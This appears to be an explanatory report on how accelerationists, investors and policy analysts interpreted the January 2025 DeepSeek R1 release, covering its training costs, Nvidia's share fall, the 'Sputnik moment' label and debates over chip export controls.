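# How accelerationists read the DeepSeek R1 shock, January to February 2025

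## What did DeepSeek release, and why did Nvidia's shares fall?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek R1, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through a problem in written steps before answering. DeepSeek released it with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. Shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training and running AI, fell about 17% on 27 January.

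The fall in Nvidia's shares made R1 a subject of political argument. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible with few or no legal limits, took R1 as proof that AI regulation and closed models do not work. Some said the same of US export controls on AI chips. Advocates of AI safety and of export controls drew the opposite conclusions from the same facts.

### Who the camps were

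Accelerationism's online movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", grew up on Twitter from 2022. One of accelerationism's rich backers, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, argued in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 that slowing AI down would cost lives. By February 2025 he was a major donor to President Trump and still counted himself an accelerationist, according to Marketplace's *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025). Many developers of open-weights models were allies because they feared rules that would stop them from publishing their work, though plenty of them had no particular wish for superhuman machines. The new administration was also sympathetic. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that DeepSeek's model showed "the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind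 President Biden's executive order on AI, as NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported.

People who feared large-scale harm from AI opposed the accelerationists. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, told Marketplace that the world was closer to building advanced AI than to knowing how to control it. Supporters of export controls often sided with the safety advocates that January, though a person can want to keep chips from China without worrying about superhuman AI.

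These labels are loose, and many of the best-informed commentators fit neither camp. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, Dean Ball (2025) attacked state AI laws and defended open weights, as an accelerationist would, but denied that R1 showed export controls had failed.

### From V3 to the crash

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading, spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, and specialists had followed DeepSeek's papers for at least a year before R1. In late December 2024 the company released V3, the model on which R1 was built, and reported the cost of about $6 million that would later alarm investors. It released R1 on 20 January, the day Trump took office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Within a week, Americans had heard about both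 that plan and DeepSeek's much lower figure. DeepSeek's free app reached first place in Apple's US App Store by 26 January, by Ball's account, and Nvidia's shares fell the next day.

### What V3 and R1 are

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in separate blocks, called "experts", and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them, so the model uses only about 37 billion parameters per token. Training therefore takes far less compute, or processing power, than it would for an ordinary model of the same total size. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, did much of the arithmetic with low-precision 8-bit numbers, and wrote code that let the chips exchange data while calculating.

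*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training V3 on questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer can mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them for correctness and format. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's average score from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that scored above average became more likely in future, and the rest less likely. The team gave the model no examples of how to reason, but during training its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

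R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team trained the model on thousands of readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 more samples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The obvious comparison was o1, which OpenAI had shown in September 2024 without publishing its method. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. The analyst Ben Thompson therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote that o1 had "stood alone as the only reasoning model on the market" (quoted in Gruber, 2025). But o1 was still the leading reasoning model, and DeepSeek's own results put R1 very close to it.

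| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

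DeepSeek published scores for R1 and o1 on 11 measures, and o1 led on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Two of those six are the rating and the percentile from the same programming contests, so the models were about even. The table includes measures on which R1 trailed, which weakens the complaint by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek left out the benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. Companies do choose which tests to publish, though, so Epoch AI guessed that o1 was still slightly better overall.

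DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much. The gap overstated the difference in efficiency. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

### The $5.576 million

The most famous number of those weeks, $5,576,000, was the estimated cost of training V3, though people often attached it to R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, versions of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The main training run took 2,664,000 chip-hours, an extension that let the model handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The estimate multiplies the total, 2,788,000 chip-hours, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

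This is a final-run cost, meaning the rental price of the compute used in a model's last training run. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips for that run rather than renting them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". In ablation experiments, researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The sum also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster.

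The arithmetic supports DeepSeek's reported GPU hours, which some people suspected it of lying about. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's cluster could do that in the reported time while running at only about 23% of its theoretical speed, which makes the reported cost, if anything, a bit high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the same model and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours.

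The saving was still real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality that took 30.84 million hours to train on the better H100s, about 11 times as many hours as V3. Much of that gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses.

Only outside estimates exist for DeepSeek's total spending. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and its parent had spent more than $500 million on chips over the years. They estimated the total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, without saying over what period. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought a single year of operations probably cost closer to $500 million, and perhaps more than $1 billion. Both sets of estimates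 are guesses based on chip counts and staff numbers, but even the lowest is about 90 times the widely quoted cost of V3's final training run. American companies also spend far more in total than on their final runs, so it makes more sense to compare final runs with each other. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival from 2024, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 cost considerably less than that, but nowhere near a hundred times less.

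DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of turning V3 into R1 until September 2025, when it published a revised paper in *Nature*. The extra training took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this was on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million in January, assuming that the model wrote 65,536 answers per training step; the actual number was 512. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek hid the figure because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. If the disclosure is accurate, they were wrong, since the reinforcement learning used 512 chips for less than two weeks. The new figure, like the old one, excludes the preparatory experiments.

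### The fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% on Monday 27 January, from Friday's close of $142.62 to $118.58. NBC DFW reported that the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US history and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. On Tuesday the shares rose 8.8% to $128.99, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss.

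The simplest explanation is that investors expected less demand for chips. If a good model needs only a few million dollars of compute, the big technology companies might be overspending. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor described "fears of peak spending on GPUs" (the type of chip Nvidia sells), but disagreed with those fears and told clients to buy. Power and infrastructure companies fell along with chipmakers, and together the firms with a stake in AI lost more than $1 trillion, according to Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff*. These wider losses support the explanation, since a problem specific to Nvidia would probably not have lowered the share prices of electricity suppliers.

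A second explanation is specific to Nvidia. Its customers pay partly for fast connections between chips and for the software that makes the chips work together. DeepSeek's engineers had got excellent results from chips with slower connections by writing better code, and anyone could now run their model on other hardware. Alex Cheema, who builds software for running AI on ordinary computers, calculated that memory cost about $26 per gigabyte in an Apple M2 Ultra and about $312 in an Nvidia H100. Nvidia may therefore have been less protected from competitors than investors had assumed. But Broadcom's shares also fell 17%, even though it helps large companies design their own alternatives to Nvidia's chips and should have gained from any such weakness.

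Others blamed US trade policy. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" suggested that traders now expected much harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. Tariffs were another possible cause, but Trump didn't announce his plan to tax foreign-made chips until that evening, after the market had closed, so investors would have had to anticipate it.

Fear about demand best explains which shares fell, but investors' mood seems the likelier reason they fell on that particular Monday. V3's cost had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The news that weekend was that DeepSeek's app had topped a chart and that people outside the technology industry had started talking about it. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and they traded at nearly 60 times earnings, against 22 for the S&P 500, so holders had a lot to lose and little reason to wait before selling.

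### The Jevons reply

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had responded to the fear about demand on Sunday night, before the American markets opened and Nvidia's shares fell. His post began, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Nadella expected the same of AI, writing that its use would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and easier to get. The Cantor analysts also predicted an industry "wanting more compute, not less".

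The Jevons effect is possible but not guaranteed. If an answer from an AI model needs a tenth of the compute it did before, total compute doubles if people ask for 20 times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many. For total compute to rise, use must grow by a larger factor than efficiency, which means the price elasticity of demand must be greater than one. The effect fails when people run out of things worth asking for, when another shortage, such as electricity, limits use, or when sellers keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices. Even if total compute rises, Nvidia benefits only if customers keep buying it from Nvidia.

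In January 2025 nobody could measure that elasticity, but early signs supported Nadella's view. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was "overhyped" but closer to the truth than talk of a glut, since the price of H100s was already rising as people rushed to run DeepSeek's models. Morgan Stanley's analysts consistently heard from people in the industry that plans to buy chips had not changed. Reasoning models also use more compute per question, because they write thousands of words before they answer. Nvidia emphasised this when it praised R1 as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", its term for getting better answers by using more compute on each one.

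Nvidia's shares had recovered their losses by the summer of 2025, and that October Nvidia became the first company with a market value of $5 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending from roughly $250 billion in 2024 to roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it for AI data centres.

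## What did Andreessen mean by "AI's Sputnik moment"?

Marc Andreessen described R1 in two different ways within three days. On Friday 24 January 2025 he wrote on X that he had rarely seen such an impressive breakthrough, and he called the open release "a profound gift to the world". Ars Technica's *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store* noted that his praise added to the growing excitement about DeepSeek. On Sunday 26 January he wrote, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, was the first artificial satellite, and it convinced many Americans that a hostile power had overtaken them. That makes it an unusual comparison for a release he had just called a gift.

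Andreessen's Sunday post was one sentence long, so journalists had to interpret it. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, treated it as a warning that China had caught up. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) took it to imply that American dominance in AI was under threat. TechCrunch's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* recalled that Sputnik had pushed the United States to invest seriously in space.

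### Andreessen's own explanation

Andreessen explained his view at length that February in *The Battle For Tech Supremacy*, an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. In the abridged version by MD of Bright Company, he said that the United States still led in AI and that most of the ideas in DeepSeek's models came from American and European research going back to the 1940s. He was impressed that DeepSeek had applied those ideas well and then given the result away, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed. People worried about sending data to China could run R1 themselves on about $6,000 of hardware, or use a copy on an American company's servers. He was also pleased because he thought the safety advocates and governments who wanted to restrict AI would now fail.

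Andreessen said the immediate winners were users, for whom AI had become about 30 times cheaper, and the immediate losers were the closed labs and Nvidia. He thought demand might eventually grow enough for all of them to do well. His 30-fold figure is close to the gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's prices, so it overstates the technical gain.

In the interview, Andreessen also said the United States might lose the AI race to China if the law stopped American companies from training on books, and he repeated an unproven theory that DeepSeek had trained on pirated books that American labs were afraid to use. But he mostly treated R1 as pressure on American companies to improve. His descriptions of R1 as a "gift" and a "Sputnik" moment are therefore fairly consistent, because DeepSeek had embarrassed companies that charged much more for a similar model by giving everyone a good one.

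### How a16z joined the gift to the threat

Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had already tried to join the two ideas in an essay of 31 January, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). The essay began with Sputnik, which did little except beep but frightened the US government into an "expensive crash program". Americans landed on the moon in 1969, and decades of American dominance in science and engineering followed.

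Rampell thought comparing R1 to Sputnik was imprecise and probably too modest. Rockets depend on scarce materials, and a team that blows one up needs about a year to build another. Anyone can copy software instantly, so a small team anywhere can reach every phone in the world. AI also has far wider uses than the missiles of the space race. Rampell expected it to become "the brain layer for everything", including almost every kind of work and perhaps most of the information people read.

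Andreessen cared who controls AI because a model's answers about Tiananmen Square, Covid lockdowns or Israel depend on who made it, where it runs and what data it was trained on. Nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at an answer, so a hostile government could bias the answers without users noticing.

Rampell turned this argument for fearing R1 into one for welcoming it by pointing out that DeepSeek had published the model. Opponents of open models had worried that China would copy American ones, and now American companies were rushing to use or copy a Chinese one. He expected cheaper AI to lead to an explosion of new applications, through the Jevons effect. He also thought America had the advantage in building them, because the Chinese government had made life so hard for its entrepreneurs. He cited a fall in new Chinese start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to around 260 in 2024. He concluded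 that America needed open innovation and light regulation to benefit from R1.

The argument is weakest in its step from control to openness. An American company that runs R1 on its own computers keeps its data away from DeepSeek and can retrain the model. But the company still inherits whatever DeepSeek's training put into the weights, and Rampell had just said that nobody can see clearly inside them. TechCrunch mentioned a test in which R1 refused to answer 85% of prompts about China. A subtle slant is much harder to find than a refusal, which developers can notice and try to train away.

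The firm returned to the subject on 6 February in a podcast, *DeepSeek*, whose full title includes the phrase "America's Sputnik Moment for AI?" Sinofsky and Casado (2025) discussed how founders, researchers and policymakers should act if the label was right, and looked for lessons in the history of the internet. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft, is a board partner at a16z, and Martin Casado is a general partner.

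Sinofsky made his argument at greater length in an essay, *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*. He wrote that the large American companies had tried to "scale up" AI by spending ever more on chips and data, an approach that, in the history of computing, had eventually lost to cheaper and more numerous machines. AT&T, for example, had planned to build the internet by enlarging its telephone network, and it lost to companies using simpler equipment and free software. Sinofsky thought someone was bound to do the same in AI. He found it unfortunate that a Chinese company had done it, but he dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that China was destined to out-engineer the United States, and he called DeepSeek "just a wakeup call".

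Sinofsky admitted that all this was "confirmation bias" on his part, and V3 only partly fits his pattern. DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to build a very large model, and companies with more chips could use the same methods to build a better one.

Casado told TechCrunch that the United States was clearly not alone in its technical ability and should invest in innovation instead of hampering it. He argued that open source did not help China, and that stopping American companies from publishing their models would only lead fewer people to use American technology.

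a16z had money at stake in this argument. According to TechCrunch, it had invested heavily in Databricks, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which are among the largest companies working on open AI models, and all three stood to gain if customers and governments came to favour such models. It had political connections as well. Its former partner Sriram Krishnan was now Trump's senior policy adviser on AI, and Andreessen had himself been advising Trump, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley praising Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. In the February interview Andreessen was frank about how his job suited his opinions. A founder has to choose one plan, he said, but a venture capitalist can fund a hundred companies with contradictory plans, which makes it easy to favour competition among all of them.

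Trump's response was similar to the firm's. On 27 January he said that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries", and he seemed pleased that somebody had found a cheaper method.

There is much less evidence of how self-described accelerationists outside a16z read R1, such as Guillaume Verdon, who helped found e/acc as "Beff Jezos", or Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The best-documented accelerationist reading therefore comes from one investment firm, and others in the movement may have seen R1 differently.

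### Psyop or theft?

Some of Andreessen's fellow investors thought he had been fooled. On the Friday that Andreessen called R1 a gift, Neal Khosla, a health-technology entrepreneur whose father's firm was an early investor in OpenAI, called DeepSeek "a ccp state psyop + economic warfare to make american ai unprofitable". (A psyop is a psychological operation, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) Khosla believed DeepSeek was faking its low costs to justify low prices, hoping that customers would switch and American companies would suffer. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called the $5 million figure "bogus".

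Luckey had a point if he meant that the figure left out most of what DeepSeek had spent, though the arithmetic supports it as the cost of the final run. Khosla's theory is less plausible. DeepSeek published the weights, so American companies could run R1 themselves and would soon have discovered a faked running cost. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that DeepSeek had largely surprised the Chinese government too. Rampell also rejected the psyop theory. He wrote that a major advance from China was not surprising because the country is very good at mathematics, and pointed to its first places in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2019 to 2023.

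The more serious accusation was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, in breach of its terms of use, and David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of this. *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reported that Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital is a major investor in OpenAI, had criticised "pro America" technologists for "openly supporting a Chinese model" that had learned from American ones. Aaron Jacobson welcomed DeepSeek's openness, and his investment firm, NEA, had declined to invest in OpenAI partly because its models were closed. In these cases at least, investors' opinions of R1 matched their firms' investment decisions.

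In the podcast interview, Andreessen replied that the American labs had also built on other people's work. Google invented the Transformer, the design behind large language models, and published it in 2017. The first paper on neural networks dates from 1943. He thought no lab had a moral claim to complete control. His reply answers the moral complaint reasonably well, but it doesn't address the breach of contract or settle how much R1 depended on OpenAI's work.

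The evidence on that last question mostly favours DeepSeek. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers later told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the base model's training data, which came from the web, probably included some AI-generated text. Distillation also can't explain the design that let DeepSeek train V3 with so little compute.

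The accusation is hard to reconcile with the Sputnik label, because if DeepSeek had mostly copied OpenAI, R1 would be weak evidence that China could match American research on its own. People were still arguing over distillation in July 2026, when Sinofsky, in *Hardcore Software*, opposed attempts to get governments to intervene against it.

### Does the comparison hold?

The Soviet Union was first into orbit in 1957 and kept its rocket designs secret. R1, by contrast, appeared four months after OpenAI had shown o1, and DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on its methods. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, therefore preferred to call R1's release a "Google moment". Around 2004, he recalled, Google had explained how its technology worked and how others could do the same. Wong expected other companies to copy DeepSeek's methods within months. He thought people were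 overreacting because the model was Chinese, and that the markets would have had no reason to fall if a poorly funded lab in the American Midwest had made the same discovery.

Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI, instead called R1 "a Buran moment", Reason reported, after the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. Mayne was right that the United States came first, but a mere copy would not have interested American engineers much, and according to Andreessen, Meta was taking DeepSeek's work apart to improve its own models.

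The British writer Kenan Malik rejected the analogy altogether. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) argued that it revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek, whose chatbot was no technical advance on its rivals. He cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which the chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time. The figures for ten leading chatbots were 40% and 22%, so DeepSeek's made false claims less often but gave no answer much more often. Malik thought the real change was economic, because DeepSeek had matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost and so punctured Silicon Valley's mystique. This somewhat undervalues the engineers' work, since training V3 with so much less compute than Meta had needed for a comparable model was a technical achievement.

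The journalist Fareed Zakaria defended the comparison in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, calling the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He wrote that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas R1 came from a private company and upset the assumption that American money, chips and innovation guaranteed a large lead.

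Even people who accepted the label disagreed about what should follow from it. The United States responded to Sputnik with heavy state spending, including the creation of NASA in 1958 and a large expansion of science education. Rampell admired the crash programme but recommended light regulation, and Andreessen said in his interview that the big AI labs should not get subsidies or special treatment. People can admire the urgency of 1957 without wanting to repeat the spending, but they can't then use the space race as evidence that deregulation works. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was sceptical of the "Sputnik" calls for the government to support American AI companies and weaken regulation.

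Export controls caused a similar disagreement. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, also called DeepSeek a wake-up call. But he wanted the United States to innovate faster and tighten its controls on chips. The economist Samuel Hammond, who supported the controls, pointed out that nobody had responded to Sputnik by lifting restrictions on satellite exports.

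Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, feared that the analogy would feed a panic over DeepSeek and start an all-out race with China, in which the government might even press companies to drop their safety work. There had been a similar panic in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour although the United States was ahead. Mowshowitz thought Trump's boast that America would "dominate everything" was closer to the truth than the alarm over DeepSeek, because the United States still had the better models and far more compute.

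### The label a year later

By January 2026 the comparison looked overblown. Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called R1 a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", and noted that DeepSeek's app had fallen out of the top 500 in the US App Store. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that month that the best Chinese work was still about six months behind and that the response to R1 had been "a massive overreaction in the West". But Siegler thought the analogy worked if taken literally. The United States was already close to reaching space when Sputnik launched in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite less than four months later. Sputnik sped up work Americans were already doing, and he thought DeepSeek had done much the same. He also credited DeepSeek with helping China take the lead in open models.

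Andreessen was still impressed in January 2026. According to LongPort, he compared DeepSeek's release to a supernova in an interview that month, and said it was completely unexpected that such a model had come from a hedge fund. But although he had welcomed DeepSeek's weights as a gift, he and his firm had also begun to emphasise the danger. In May 2025, according to the podcast summary *Marc Andreessen* (2025), he talked about Marxist values in DeepSeek's models and a world that runs on Chinese software. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), published in April 2026 and named after the firm's other founder, describes DeepSeek as running inside every major American company and university lab, and blames Biden's policies for "handing cultural dominance to Beijing's weights".

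## Did R1 show that chip export controls had failed?

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, to slow Chinese progress in AI. Just over two years later, DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as OpenAI's o1. Some critics of the controls concluded that they had failed. Others thought they had backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek's engineers to invent more efficient methods.

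Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued on 29 January 2025 that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, because they forced DeepSeek's engineers to use chips sparingly, which engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to do. The argument depended on DeepSeek's reported training costs being accurate. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* likewise described R1 as arriving "contrary to what export controls promised".

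The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called DeepSeek the "clearest, most unambiguous failure" of a policy that also included the campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. It also objected to the policy's aim, asking how Americans gain from holding back the economy of 17% of the world's people, and denied that AI was a race.

Ben Thompson was more cautious in his newsletter, Stratechery. He thought the United States was justified in keeping chips from China, and that its shrinking lead in software arguably made doing so more important. But he thought the early controls had "directly led to DeepSeek's innovations", and that in the long run they would encourage China to build a rival chip industry.

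An unnamed Chinese engineer made a similar long-run argument in a rebuttal that was popular in China, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. He conceded that the controls made good chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs, but he did not think they could keep China out, because it had capital, supply chains and its own chip designs.

None of these critics wrote as an accelerationist. Thompson came closest, since he wanted less regulation and saw "no stopping this train". The Internet Governance Project rejected the idea of national rivalry behind Andreessen's Sputnik comparison. Brookings quoted Andreessen's two January posts about R1, but he mentioned chips in neither, so they are not evidence that he or a16z opposed the controls. Chamath Palihapitiya, a Silicon Valley investor, did want looser controls. He proposed letting China buy chips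 for inference (running finished models) and admitted a conflict of interest.

### What the controls had actually blocked

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the H800's links and left its computing power alone. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but took almost a year to correct it. Without that delay, DeepSeek might have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

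The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* therefore dated the controls' real effect from October 2023. On that view, R1 was the product of a badly drafted rule and is little evidence of how a well-drafted one would work. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chip controls can't work in principle, but it is less reassuring about how they work in practice, because Nvidia had designed a legal chip faster than the government could ban it. In January 2025 the H20 was still on sale in China, and supporters of the controls were already asking the government to ban it too.

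Dean Ball's defence of the controls is more persuasive because he called himself a sceptic of export controls that week. He worried that Biden's last set of chip rules might push countries such as Malaysia towards Chinese hardware, but he denied that R1 was evidence that the controls had failed. He wrote that the method behind a reasoning model is an algorithm, and that no government can stop good researchers from discovering one. He had bet that a Chinese company would replicate o1 within three months, and DeepSeek published results from a preview of R1 in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI had shown o1.

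Ball thought the controls could at most deny China a computing ecosystem, meaning enough chips to serve good models to millions of people. Critics could fairly answer that this standard is easier to meet than the one many people had applied before R1. Ball noted that some observers had wrongly expected Chinese companies to be far behind by 2025.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek worked around its chips' slower links. Each of its servers holds eight H800s joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, which Nvidia had cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, which sends every token to eight specialised experts and one shared expert. The experts are spread over many chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data.

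To reduce traffic, DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so it crossed the slow network between servers no more than four times. NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside each server. The engineers also sent some data as 8-bit numbers, half the size of the usual 16-bit ones. To hide the remaining delay, they had the chips calculate on one small batch of data while exchanging data for another. Thompson added that they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. That required programming in PTX, a low-level language few developers use.

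Thompson concluded that DeepSeek's design decisions made sense only for a company limited to H800s. He thought that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped most of this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies, and he credited its innovations to "very talented engineers", saying the controls were not the main reason for them.

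Thompson's explanation fits the communication code well, since nobody would give up 20 processing units per chip without a reason. But most of DeepSeek's saving came from elsewhere. Using only a few experts per token saves compute on any chip. DeepSeek also compressed the data a model stores about each earlier token in a conversation. Zhao and colleagues put this at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The compression makes a model cheaper to run on either an H100 or an H800. Scarcity probably explains the code that kept slow links from wasting these savings, but much less of the savings themselves.

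RAND pointed out that a shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run, and that American companies constantly make their models more efficient without an embargo. Heim and Huang suspected that DeepSeek's efficiency had depended on plenty of chips. It had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, older Nvidia chips it had bought before the controls, and could use them for trial and error. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) accepted that necessity had made DeepSeek look for tricks, but noted that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their chips to become more inventive.

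### Amodei's trend argument

In his essay, Amodei also gave a reason to think DeepSeek's low cost needed no special explanation. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold every year, as researchers find better methods and chips improve. He called this a guess, but RAND's figures support it. Better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving per year, and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, a 1.4-fold gain per year. Multiplied together, these give a roughly fourfold drop in cost each year.

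Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fell fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. But he thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, and that a model of V3's quality needed only about half as much compute. He multiplied four by two and concluded that a model costing eight times less than Sonnet would be "totally normal", and that V3 was on trend at best.

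The calculation slightly favours his case. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so by Amodei's own count it was only 7 to 10 months behind Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period, or about 4.5 to 6.3 after adjusting for quality. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper at $5.6 million, which is on trend, but if it cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and somewhat ahead. The factor of two used to adjust for quality was also Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's product.

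The trend weakens the backfire argument because an ordinary fall in costs can't show that the controls had an unusual effect. Amodei did think it was new for a Chinese company to be the one demonstrating the expected saving. The Chinese engineer agreed that R1 was a predictable step, but drew the opposite lesson. He thought that if any well-funded team could have built such a model by 2025, the technology was already spreading too fast for the United States to contain.

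Amodei also rejected the idea that cheaper training makes chips less important. He wrote that companies spend the savings on training better models, so the company with the most chips still gains the most from a new method. Heim and Huang distinguished an "access effect", which lets smaller companies reach an existing level of ability, from a "performance effect", which lets companies with large clusters go beyond it. DeepSeek's methods would produce both effects. DeepSeek had published the methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips.

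### Fifty thousand chips or a million

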